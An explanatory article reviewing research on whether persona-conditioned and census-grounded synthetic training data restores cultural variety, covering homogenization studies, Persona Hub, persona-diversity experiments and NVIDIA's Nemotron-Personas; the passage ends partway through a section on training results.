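# Culturally grounded and persona-conditioned synthetic training data: does it add cultural variety?

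## Why does synthetic training data lose cultural variety?

Synthetic data is training text written by a language model rather than by people. One model, the generator, produces the text, and developers train another model, the student, on it. Developers find this attractive because good human text is slow and expensive to commission. A generator can cheaply produce a hundred thousand questions with answers in whatever format the developer wants, even on subjects and in languages where people have published little.

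But generated text is repetitive, and the patterns it repeats reflect some cultures far more than others. If the weddings, quarrels and family dinners in a million generated stories all follow one pattern, a model trained on them has little chance to learn any other. Researchers call it homogenization when differences between cultures, or between people within one culture, disappear from generated text or from a model's behaviour. Several groups are now trying to restore the variety by changing the generator's prompt. It is not yet clear whether this produces real cultural variety or the generator's stereotypes of other cultures.

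### Why one prompt returns near-repeats

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. Sending the same prompt a thousand times therefore draws a thousand texts from the same probability distribution. If a few ideas have most of the probability, the texts will mostly repeat those ideas, even if the wording differs. Developers can raise the "temperature" to make unlikely tokens more likely, or use a cutoff called top-p to exclude the least likely tokens and keep the text coherent. Neither setting helps much to produce ideas to which the model gives almost no probability.

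Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the strength of this effect in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind users send to chatbots, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, reporting 25 models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and compared the answers in pairs. Near-identical texts score close to 1, and random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

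These numbers overstate the convergence, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ. Random pairs are therefore a weak comparison, and Jiang and colleagues themselves call them a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Jiang's same-request pairs exceed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Newer models show it too. Fifteen models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, averaged 0.805 on the same statistic. Of their 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river,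 and the rest used many rarer images, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers.

Neither study compared the models with people, who also describe time as a river. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) made that comparison for fiction, using stories from ten models and human stories from r/WritingPrompts, an online forum where many people write to the same prompt. The model stories resembled one another more than the human stories did, according to both human judges and three automatic methods. Neither raising the temperature nor telling the model what to avoid changed this much. The case for homogenization is therefore fairly solid for stories, but for open-ended text in general it rests on a similarity score that nobody has calibrated against human answers.

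*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that newer generators will fix the loss of variety, and only tentative support for mixing several. The study tracked five families of openly released models from 2024 to 2026, using English prompts and 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew less alike on 14 of 21 such measures. A dataset from a single generator is therefore probably more repetitive now than it would have been two years ago, while a dataset from several gains some variety. Much of that gain is in vocabulary and in how answers open and close. The evidence on content is mixed, since overall embeddings moved 10% closer together between models, but a finer sentence-by-sentence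 comparison showed answers moving 9.6% further apart.

The concentration on a few ideas seems to start early in training. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it follows instructions. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that answers were already highly similar after the first round of fine-tuning, before any training on human preferences. To test whether the fine-tuning data had caused this, they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, a tendency it can only have acquired in pretraining.

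They then tried to change the model's favourite images. Adding one training example that used the model's most common image for a topic pushed that image to between 48% and 92% of outputs. One example with an unfamiliar image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and for time it took five to seven copies before the model picked up such an image. This is a small experiment on metaphors with a single model, but it suggests that a few unfamiliar examples may not be enough to shift a student model. Whether variety in the data survives training is therefore a separate question.

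### The default has a location

Repetition would matter less for culture if the repeated answers came from everywhere. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, put a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede to eight models, 50 times each. The survey yields six scores for a population, on matters such as individualism and the acceptance of hierarchy, and Luther and Brown compared the models' scores with the published scores of six countries. With no country in the prompt, five of the eight models came out closest to the United States. (Two of the others, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, came out closest to Iran, which is odd enough to suggest some caution about the instrument.)

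Naming a country in the prompt reduced the total distance from the targets across the six countries for seven of the eight models. France was a worrying exception for makers of synthetic data. When told to answer as if they were French, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 209 points from the French scores and 60 from the American ones.

### What researchers measure when they measure culture

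Luther and Brown equate a culture with a country and describe it by average survey answers, as is normal in this field. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that research on language models rarely defines culture and instead uses stand-ins: a region, a language, or a topic such as food, etiquette or values. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, cite a survey of more than 90 papers, none of which explicitly defined culture. They define it as a process in which people create and dispute shared meanings. Such a process seems hard to record as data, and researchers use the stand-ins because data on them is available.

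Country, language and survey values each capture only part of a culture. A country contains regions, religions, classes and generations that may differ from one another more than neighbouring countries do, and emigrants take their culture abroad. People in Lagos, Manila and Glasgow all speak English, and a speaker in a multilingual place may switch languages with the occasion. Survey values are the answers people gave an interviewer on a given day, chosen from a fixed list. They don't show how people tell a joke, console a neighbour or end a story. Plum and colleagues add that survey methods are static, while the behaviour they are meant to describe changes with the situation.

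The World Values Survey (WVS) is the human reference this research uses most. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981, with the seventh between 2017 and 2022. In each country, interviewers give the same questionnaire to a representative sample, usually of a thousand or more adults. They ask, for example, how important religion is in the person's life, whether most people can be trusted, and how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. The organisers publish each person's answers, so researchers can compute both a country's average and how much its people disagree. The WVS can't establish whether a generated story or conversation feels true to a place, and it has all the limitations that come from grouping people by country and asking closed questions.

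### Three remedies, and where each one acts

Researchers have tried three main changes to the prompt. The first is persona conditioning. A persona is a short description of an imagined person, such as a retired bus driver in Recife who sings in a church choir. The developer asks the generator to write as that person or for them. Persona Hub, the best-known collection, holds a billion personas. The second has the generator simulate conversations between people of different cultures, in the hope that contrast and disagreement bring out what a single voice would leave out. The third starts from a seed, a piece of outside material such as a survey answer, a local story or an ethnographer's notes. Grounding means tying personas or generated text to data from real people or places in this way.

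A little notation shows where these changes act. Write *k* for the persona or seed and *x* for the text that comes out. The developer draws *k* from some distribution p(*k*), and the generator then writes *x* from its own distribution p(*x*|*k*), the probability of each text given that persona or seed. The finished dataset is a mixture:

p(*x*) = Σ p(*k*) · p(*x*|*k*), summed over all *k*.

Sending one prompt many times uses a single *k*. Adding personas spreads the draws over many values of *k*, and the developer can make that spread realistic by matching p(*k*) to outside data, such as census tables of a country's mix of ages, jobs and regions. Even a perfect census doesn't change the second factor, because what the generator writes for a given bus driver in Recife depends on its training. Everything in *x* about Brazilian life comes either from the generator or from *k*, so new cultural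 content can enter only if *k* contains some. A job title and a city contain very little, while a page of someone's recollections contains more, although the generator may still rewrite it in its usual style. A simulated conversation has the same limitation as a persona prompt, because the generator writes both sides.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, ran a clean test of this. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, which makes p(*k*) as even as possible. The 11,800 stories included local details, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but overwhelmingly followed one plot. Somebody lives in or returns to a small town, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and puts things right by organising a community event. The study covers only one model and has not yet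 been peer reviewed, but *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) found a similar pattern. With the culture-specific words masked, stories for different nationalities shared more multi-word phrases, as one would expect if the generator had filled local names into a common template.

The quality of p(*x*|*k*) may not be fixed, because a generator may contain more cultural knowledge than a prompt with little detail draws out. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) reports a study called TALES, in which 108 annotators from 71 regions of India examined 540 generated stories and found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of them. When the TALES researchers turned those errors into quiz questions, they found that for most of the errors, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not reliably apply it when writing freely. If this holds more widely, a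 more detailed persona could improve the text without any outside content, by making the right knowledge relevant.

It is uncertain how much variety a persona can elicit from a model. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many directions the answers' embeddings spread in rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They used one persona for every request, so the result is weak evidence about a large and varied set of personas. But it shows that an embedding score can rise a lot with hardly any measurable gain in the number of distinct ideas.

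### Variety between countries and variety within them

Even a good measure of ideas would be incomplete, because "more variety" can mean more difference between countries or more difference among people within a country. Statisticians separate these by splitting total variance into a between-group part and a within-group part. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar split for language models, treating each model as a group, and the same can be done with countries.

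In an invented example, two countries of equal size answer a yes/no question. In country A, 70% of people answer yes, and in country B, 30% do. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the overall average is 0.5. The variance of a yes/no answer is the share of yes times the share of no, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.2 from the overall average, so the between-country variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within each country is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A generator that answers the question for both populations could go wrong in one of two ways.

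| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Between | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Caricature | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Flattening | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Caricature means that the generated groups differ more from one another than the real groups do. In the table, everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no, which exaggerates a modest difference in averages. Flattening means that the generated groups differ less than the real ones, and in the table the two countries no longer differ at all. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) uses both terms in its subtitle, for simulated survey populations. The total is 0.25 in all three rows, so a developer who computed one diversity score for the whole dataset would see no change from the real answers in either case.

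A single score catches some failures. If the generator answers yes 90% of the time for both countries, the total drops to 0.09. This case is closer to the everyday repetition that Jiang and colleagues measured. But splitting the score into two parts also misses some failures. If the generator swaps the countries, with 30% yes in A and 70% in B, both parts still match the real values exactly (0.04 and 0.21), even though the answers for both countries are wrong. Catching this error requires a separate check of fidelity, meaning how closely the generated answers for one country match the answers its own people gave.

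## Do large persona sets make generated data more diverse?

Using more personas should add variety if each one gives the generator a new starting point. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest attempt, Persona Hub, built at the technology company Tencent. Later studies suggest that personas usually make the wording of generated text more varied, though often only slightly. There is much less evidence that they add new ideas, and almost none that a bigger collection adds new cultures.

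### How Persona Hub reached a billion

Ge and colleagues gave a language model one web text at a time and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. Given a clinical guideline on injections for children, the model inferred a paediatric nurse who keeps children safe and comfortable during the procedure. More detailed texts led to more detailed personas. For instance, the model inferred a physicist who specialises in superconductivity and wants to follow a claimed room-temperature superconductor from a paper about that material.

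This step misses people who rarely appear on the web, such as children, beggars and film crews. To reach them, Ge and colleagues showed the model an existing persona and asked who has a close relationship with that person. From the nurse, the model produced a chronically ill child who gets regular injections, a colleague who supports young patients through play, and a sales representative who supplies the clinic. The researchers repeated this process six times for each starting persona, based on the theory that six links of acquaintance connect any two people.

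Many of the billions of descriptions collected by this point were near-copies, and two filters targeted these. The first, MinHash, quickly estimates word overlap, which is the number of words two descriptions share divided by the number of different words in the pair. The second compared embeddings, which can catch descriptions that say the same thing in different words. Each filter removed a persona if its similarity to another was above 0.9. Simple rules then removed poor descriptions, leaving 1,015,863,523 personas.

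A threshold of 0.9 is lenient. If two descriptions each contain 20 different words and share 18 of them, their overlap is 18/22, or 0.82, and both pass the first filter. The billion personas are therefore descriptions that are not almost identical, and fewer than a billion must describe clearly different people. Ge and colleagues suggest a threshold as strict as 0.5 for developers who need only a million personas but want them to be very different.

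Using a persona can be as simple as adding it to the prompt. In one example, a prompt for a maths problem includes a linguist interested in language and social interaction. In the generated problem, a Dr. Smith studies 100 conversations, of which 60 contain "How are you?", 45 contain "Thank you" and 20 contain both. The task is to find how many contain at least one of the phrases (85). When the prompt is for a geometry problem instead, the same linguist seats eight people around a ten-foot table to discuss sociolinguistics.

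The persona changed the story, but the first problem is still a textbook exercise on overlapping sets. The generator also filled in whatever the persona left out. It turned a removal driver into John, whose truck does 20 miles to the gallon, and a chemist into another Dr. Smith. Neither persona mentioned a country, but the generator chose English names and, for the driver, American units.

### Why a mathematics score can't show cultural coverage

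Persona Hub's best-known result is in mathematics. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million problems, each with a different persona, and had GPT-4o solve them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1.07 million of these. It scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The developers' own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-7B scored 49.6%, and two preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored a little over 64%. The result was remarkable for such a small model in 2024 but is now mostly of historical interest.

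The experiment shows that the problems were useful for training, but not how much the personas contributed, because it had no comparison model trained on a million GPT-4 problems written without them. MATH scores are even weaker evidence about cultural coverage. A problem about a truck in Ohio trains the same arithmetic as one about a truck in Lagos, so a model trained only on problems set in Ohio could score just as well.

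Ge and colleagues also tested variety more directly by taking pairs of personas with a known similarity, generating one problem from each persona, and comparing the problems. Similar personas tended to give similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. Even when two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. They concluded that Persona Hub can ensure diversity even at the scale of a billion texts.

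This conclusion doesn't follow from comparing pairs. Suppose a generator could produce only 100 plots and used them equally often. Two random problems would share a plot only 1% of the time, so the average pair would look quite different. But a billion problems would contain only 100 plots, each repeated ten million times. Problems also became more alike when the prompt required them to be about finance and probability, so repeats probably build up faster on narrow tasks.

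### Whose lives do the source pages record?

The web pages behind Persona Hub came from the RedPajama v2 corpus. According to *RedPajama* (2024), its builders took 84 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, from 2014 to April 2023. They kept only text in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. English accounts for 87.5 billion of the 113.3 billion documents, or 77%. If Ge and colleagues sampled the corpus evenly, about three quarters of the personas they inferred directly from text came from English pages.

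These languages are used well beyond Europe and North America, since Nigerians and Indians publish in English and most of Latin America writes in Spanish. But the corpus has no Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Swahili section. The collection can include the bus driver in Recife only if a model generates him from a page in one of the five languages. Even then, he would be a one- or two-sentence description of that page's imagined reader.

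I'd expect nothing in the relationship step to correct this.

The model generates the beggar from the shelter worker persona, so he will probably be the kind of beggar, and use the kind of shelter, that its training data describes most often. Ge and colleagues note that a billion personas are equal in number to about 13% of the world's population, but they did not sample the personas from any population, and the collection has no weights to show how common each kind of person is. Finding out whether prompts of this kind produce stereotypes when they do name a country requires a separate, country-by-country audit.

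### Do personas change the wording or the ideas?

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, ran two tests of whether personas make generated data more diverse. The first compared two human-written instruction sets with two that a generator wrote from Persona Hub personas. One measure, n-gram diversity, is based on the share of word sequences of several lengths that are distinct, so repeated phrases lower the score. The human-written sets, Dolly and no_robots, scored 2.33 and 2.44. Persona Hub's own instructions scored 2.00, and those of Tülu 3, an open recipe for training assistants, scored 1.51. Both persona-derived sets also did worse on the other four measures.

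This comparison shows that personas don't make generated instructions as diverse as human-written ones. We can't tell from it whether personas help at all, because it includes no instructions generated without them, and the four datasets may differ in purpose as well as authorship.

The second experiment did include that control. Kambhatla and colleagues took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and 100 detailed personas from Persona Hub. They made a coarse version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so a PR manager with insights into press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". Models answered every prompt as every persona and with no persona. To keep the comparison fair, each score covered one answer to each of the 100 prompts, with personas assigned at random. They averaged most scores over 100 such assignments. They also ran each condition with a word limit based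 on the length of the human answer.

The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested. The homogenization score uses embeddings to measure how similar the answers are in meaning, so a lower score means more varied answers.

| Answers | N-gram diversity | Homogenization score |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.15 | 0.58 |
| Coarse persona | 3.23 | 0.58 |
| Detailed persona | 3.26 | 0.58 |
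| No persona, word limit | 3.32 | 0.54 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 3.37 | 0.55 |
| Detailed persona, word limit | 3.38 | 0.55 |
| Human | 3.03 | 0.53 |

*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that personas made the wording more varied, but adding detail to the personas made almost no difference. A word limit without any persona increased variety more than a detailed persona without a limit. Adding personas without a limit didn't change the homogenization score. DeepSeek's answers were more varied in wording than the human ones but more alike in meaning, so varied wording is weak evidence of varied ideas.

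Kambhatla and colleagues attribute the gain in wording diversity to model size, but in their results the gain does not rise steadily with size. With detailed personas and no word limit, n-gram diversity rose by 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3 and by 0.04 for the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but fell by 0.03 for the Llama model with 70 billion. The only large gain came from DeepSeek-V3, which differs from the Llama models in more than size.

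The sample answers help explain the numbers. When asked for the best day trips near San Francisco, DeepSeek recommended Napa Valley and Muir Woods whether it had no persona, a short PR manager persona or a detailed one. With the detailed persona, it also recommended Big Sur and Monterey and said these places suit travel videos. The persona changed how Llama 70B described the trips, but all three of its answers recommended Palm Springs, which is more than 400 miles away.

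The study covers only creative prompts in English, does not test culture, and measures wording much better than meaning. Its homogenization score may miss real changes in content, since even the human answers scored 0.53. It also paired personas with prompts at random, so many personas had little relevance to their prompts, whereas a developer could choose better matches.

Other studies have found larger effects. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), personas made generated harmful comments more varied in wording for every generator tested. Part of the gain for GPT-4o came from avoiding refusals, which tend to sound alike. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training assistants, reports that removing personas made the dataset's prompts substantially easier and less diverse. In both tasks, the generator invents what a person would say or ask, so a persona probably has more influence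 than it does when the generator answers a fixed question about day trips.

Generated data can also become more useful with little change in how varied its wording is. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, gave six generators structured searches for used cars and asked for the query a shopper might type. Personas based on personality traits left the share of distinct word pairs almost unchanged, while instructions about sentence form raised it. They then trained small models on the generated queries to turn queries back into search fields, and tested them on 1,214 queries written by people. Training on queries from plain prompts gave a score of 75.98 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong fields. Sentence-form instructions raised the score to 76.91 and personality personas to 77.99.

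Some of the variety was error. Ventirozos and colleagues used three judge models to check 927 generated queries that every trained model had misread. The judges rated 37% of them unfaithful to the original search, most often because the generator had dropped a condition such as a price limit. The unfaithful share was 28% for personality personas and 38% to 42% for the prompts with sentence-form instructions. These errors were easy to define because there was a structured record of the search. A generated story about a wedding in Lagos has no such record, so an invented custom could be mistaken for diversity.

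### Searching for personas that differ

These results may be weak because Persona Hub optimises for the number of personas and does little to make them behave differently. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) instead searched for a program that writes personas with a wide range of views.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes questionnaires for 50 settings, including elderly villagers in rural Japan and organic farmers in Kenya. Each has two or three axes, such as trust in neighbours or interest in technology, with several questions on a five-point scale.
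2. A persona-writing program receives the setting and the axes. It first drafts a short description of each person and their position on the axes, and then expands each draft into a full persona.
3. A language model answers the questionnaire as each persona. The average answer on each axis turns the persona into a point in a space of two or three dimensions.
4. Six measures score how well 25 such points spread out.
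5. Gemini rewrites the program's code, and the search keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, repeats this for 500 rounds in ten parallel groups.

The six measures guard against different ways of faking variety. Coverage is the share of the space that lies close to at least one persona. Hull volume is the size of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas, so extreme personas increase it. Average distance is high when personas are far apart, and minimum distance is low when any two are near-duplicates. Dispersion is the size of the largest gap. KL divergence compares the personas with an evenly spread reference set. A program could get a large hull volume from a few extreme personas with none in between, but it would then score badly on coverage and dispersion.

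On ten settings that the search had not used, the best program reached a coverage of 0.82. Nemotron Personas, which NVIDIA built to match US population statistics, reached 0.73, and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity reached 0.65. Prompts that gave the model only a name reached 0.44. The best program kept its advantage on most measures with 100 personas per setting, and when other models wrote and played the personas.

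The winning personas include numerical ratings of their own attitudes, which makes these scores less impressive. The description of Alfie Bell, a civil servant, gives him a trust-in-institutions score of 0.977, and the examples from the other top programs contain similar numbers. A model that reads this and then answers questions about trust in institutions is mostly following an instruction. The answers do vary, but their spread is weak evidence that the model can portray the people who hold those views.

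Paglieri and colleagues ran two better tests. First, they compared 100 personas from their search with 1,000 people who had taken an online personality test. Of the personas, 98% fell within the human range, and together they covered 62.9% of the human distribution, against 51.5% for Nemotron Personas. Second, they had personas argue after a car crash. Personas from other methods stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, while those from the search lost their temper or coped in other ways. Both results suggest the search recovers variety that ordinary prompts suppress. But the human sample is a single pool of test-takers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the variety belongs to the right countries.

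### Covering views and representing people

Paglieri and colleagues aim for support coverage, where a population's support is the set of all views that anyone in it holds, however rare. Representing a population also requires matching how common each view is. In the notation used earlier, coverage requires only that p(*k*) be above zero for every kind of person, while representation requires p(*k*) to match that kind's share of the population.

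A persona set that covers every combination of views can greatly overrepresent rare ones. Two questions with five possible answers each give 25 combinations. A set of 25 personas with perfect coverage has one persona for each combination, so each makes up 4% of the set. If only one real person in a thousand holds a given combination, it is forty times as common in the set as in the population. This helps when testing how a chatbot treats unusual users, one of the main uses Paglieri and colleagues have in mind. A student model trained on the same set could learn that fringe views are as common as ordinary ones.

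Covering the full range of views can even remove differences between countries. In the earlier example, 70% of people answer yes in country A and 30% in country B. One persona who says yes and one who says no cover every answer in both countries. If the developer uses the two personas equally often for each country, both countries come out at 50% yes, which is the flattening case.

Paglieri and colleagues answer that a developer with full coverage can always resample the personas to match a target population. In this example, the developer would use the yes persona for 70% of A's texts and 30% of B's. This works only if the developer has the real percentages, which are available only for questions that somebody has asked. Coverage is also limited to the axes Gemini chose, which for the Japanese villagers were community cohesion, adoption of technology and adherence to tradition. A villager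 might have named something else, and the search is not set up to spread personas along an axis it wasn't given.

### What developers now build with personas

Developers have continued to use personas in training despite the mixed evidence. Tülu 3 generated instructions using personas sampled from Persona Hub, which scored lowest in the comparison with human writing. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) instead uses personas to change how people write while keeping what they ask for. It starts from existing chatbot conversations, more than half of them real, and has a model rewrite the user's messages in the voice of a persona. A model then writes new replies to match.

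The collection has 743,010 personas from 177 countries and about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. Each persona has a background, including age, region, job and native language, and a separate list of writing habits, such as typos, emoji, abbreviations and switching between languages. The list of habits makes a large difference. In a test on 800 prompts, a judge model found that 69.2% of rewrites adopted the persona's style, compared with 5.5% for personas in the short Persona Hub format and 3.1% with no persona. The rewrites were slightly less accurate, preserving the original request in 96.1% of cases instead of 99.8%.

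Rewriting made synthetic conversations more varied in style and closer to real typing, but it made real conversations somewhat less varied. Doan and colleagues therefore think rewriting real conversations is mainly useful for extending them to more languages. When they fine-tuned Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, its replies adapted more closely to the user's style, and its scores on most capability tests were similar. These results don't show that a persona from a given country writes like people there. Doan and colleagues explicitly make no such claim, and they found that the patterns match those of real users by language but not by country.

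They also ran into stereotypes while building the personas. When the generator could choose jobs to fit a region, it produced many Swiss watchmakers and software engineers, and many farm workers in Eastern Europe and Asia. They fixed this by drawing the job independently of the region. This removes the stereotypes, but it also gives every country roughly the same mix of jobs, which erases real differences. Reproducing those differences requires data on what people in each place do for a living, which is the reason to build personas from national statistics.

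## Do personas built from national statistics bring in local culture?

Nemotron-Personas, a free collection from the chip maker NVIDIA, takes each imagined person's age, home, schooling and job from official statistics. This largely corrects who appears in generated data, which Persona Hub couldn't do because its personas came from whoever seemed likely to read a given web page. But a language model still makes up most of the person's life, including what NVIDIA calls their cultural background, so the cultural content may be no better than the model's guesses. An experiment on American political opinion suggests that these guesses do more damage when a persona contains more of them.

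### How a census table becomes a life story

In *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, Meyer and Corneil describe how their team at NVIDIA builds the collection. A program draws a record of basic facts about a person, and a language model then expands the record into a life story. The process runs in NeMo Data Designer, NVIDIA's open-source software for creating datasets one column at a time.

The basic facts come from a probabilistic graphical model, which is a set of linked probability tables. The program might draw a person's age and region first, then their education from the probabilities for that age and region, then an occupation that fits all three. Meyer and Corneil point out that drawing each fact separately would produce impossible combinations, such as a three-year-old surgeon with a long marriage.

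It would also produce errors that are harder to spot. Suppose half of a region's adults are over 60, and 20% of them have a degree, compared with 60% of younger adults, so 40% of all adults have a degree. If a program drew age and education separately, 20% of its personas would be graduates over 60 (0.5 × 0.4), twice the real share of 10% (0.5 × 0.2).

Linked tables avoid this mistake only for combinations that somebody has counted. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), the American version encodes selected combinations from Census Bureau tables. NVIDIA says its extended Japanese dataset is limited by the available data and by how complex the model can reasonably be. If no table records how religion varies by occupation within a region, for instance, the program has no way to reproduce that variation accurately.

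Still, building personas from national statistics is much better than asking a language model to imagine a population. Greco and colleagues report that a model working without statistics failed to reproduce even the US age distribution, let alone how education varies with sex and place. This is NVIDIA's own test, but the result is consistent with the surplus of Swiss watchmakers that Doan and colleagues found.

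The personality traits are the "Big Five" of academic psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and their scores don't come from a census. The program draws each score from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Meyer and Corneil describe the same curve for everyone, so personality adds variety within each country but none between countries. The program converts each score into one of five labels, from very low to very high, and attaches a ready-made description to the label. About 38% of personas are labeled average on any given trait. The description for very low openness mentions a preference for routine and traditional thinking, and the language model has to fill in what counts as traditional in Lille or Bengaluru.

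The model receives these descriptions along with the person's name, sex, age, occupation and location. In one call, it writes their cultural background, skills, career ambitions and hobbies. In a second call, it uses these to write nine portraits of the person.

| Part of the persona | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Name, sex, age, marital status, education, occupation, place | Official statistics, through linked probability tables |
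| Five personality traits | A standard bell curve, with ready-made descriptions |
| Cultural background, skills, career goals, hobbies | The language model |
| Portraits covering work, money, health, sport, arts, travel and food, plus two summaries | The language model |

In the notation used earlier, p(*k*) now splits into three factors. Write *d* for the demographic facts, *t* for the personality traits and *s* for the life story. Then:

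p(*k*) = p(*d*) · p(*t*) · p(*s*|*d*,*t*)

National statistics determine only p(*d*), the distribution of basic facts. The generator supplies p(*s*|*d*,*t*), the probability of each life story given those facts. A generator also writes the final training text from the finished persona, so a model's cultural defaults can enter through both the life story and the text.

NVIDIA tries to limit this by instructing the model to avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences. For the portraits, it tells the model never to mention the person's heritage directly, but to show it through practices and traditions. This is decent advice for a writer who knows the place, but the published prompts don't describe how people there live, so the model has to supply the practices and traditions from its training.

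In the earlier example of the retired bus driver in Recife who sings in a church choir, the program can use Brazilian statistics to produce retired drivers in Recife about as often as they occur. The choir would come from the generator, not the statistics. If the generator put every retired driver in the city into a choir, a comparison with the census would not reveal the error.

NVIDIA's announcement of its American dataset, *Nemotron-Personas-USA*, lists "cultural grounding" as a benefit and explains it as alignment with US regional and demographic statistics. This is a very narrow sense of culture, because a dataset could match those statistics and still get weddings, funerals and Sunday lunches wrong.

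### Ten countries so far

The collection covered ten countries by August 2026. The figures in the table below come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* page, and the Belgian languages come from Greco and colleagues.

| Country | Records | Personas | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 million | 6 million | English |
| Japan | 1 million | 6 million | Japanese |
| India | 3 million | 21 million | English, Hindi (in two scripts) |
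| Brazil | 1 million | 6 million | Portuguese |
| France | 1 million | 6 million | French |
| South Korea | 1 million | 7 million | Korean |
| Belgium | 1.2 million | 300,000 | Dutch, French, German, English |
| Singapore | 148,000 | 888,000 | English |
| El Salvador | 148,000 | 1 million | Spanish |
| Vietnam | 100,000 | 600,000 | Vietnamese |

A "persona" here is usually one portrait, so the six million American personas describe only a million imagined people. (Belgium seems to count differently, probably because the same 300,000 people appear in four languages.)

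Greco and colleagues say the ten datasets cover regions with about 2.4 billion people, but NVIDIA's choices of which people and places to sample left large gaps. None of the countries is in Africa or the Middle East. The Indian personas exist only in English and Hindi, although most Indians have a different first language, and the Singaporean ones exist only in English. The Vietnamese dataset covers six provinces and cities, including Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, according to Thanh Niên's *Tập dữ liệu AI tiếng Việt lọt top thịnh hành toàn cầu*. It therefore has nobody from the northern highlands, where many of the country's ethnic minorities live.

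Local culture is most likely to enter the personas through local partners. Greco and colleagues say that extra fields for each country, regional review and language-specialist models preserve distinctions that translation would lose. In Vietnam, the technology company FPT contributed local knowledge and helped validate the data. For South Korea, ZDNet Korea's *GPU 넘은 엔비디아, 한국 데이터까지 손댔다…소버린 AI 속도전* lists sources well beyond a census, including the national health insurer, an institute for rural economics and the cloud business of the internet company Naver. It also reports that the dataset reflects Korean honorifics and regional work patterns.

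Data from a health insurer, for example, could replace guesses with facts and make the health portraits more realistic, though ZDNet Korea doesn't say which fields each source informed. Reviewers who know a country could also catch invented customs. But Greco and colleagues don't say how many life stories the reviewers read or what they changed, so it is hard to know how much the review helped.

General-purpose models wrote some of the stories. NVIDIA's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* names Google's Gemma-4-31B as the writer of the Korean stories, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the writer of the Japanese ones. Both models write fluently in many languages, but fluent Korean doesn't guarantee accurate details of Korean life.

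### What the training results measure

NVIDIA uses the personas throughout the training of its Nemotron models. They play the user in simulated conversations with an assistant that has software tools, and they vary the settings of logic puzzles. They also help generate ordinary chat, instructions with precise requirements, and sensitive requests that a model should refuse. NVIDIA joins many persona records together to train the models on long documents.

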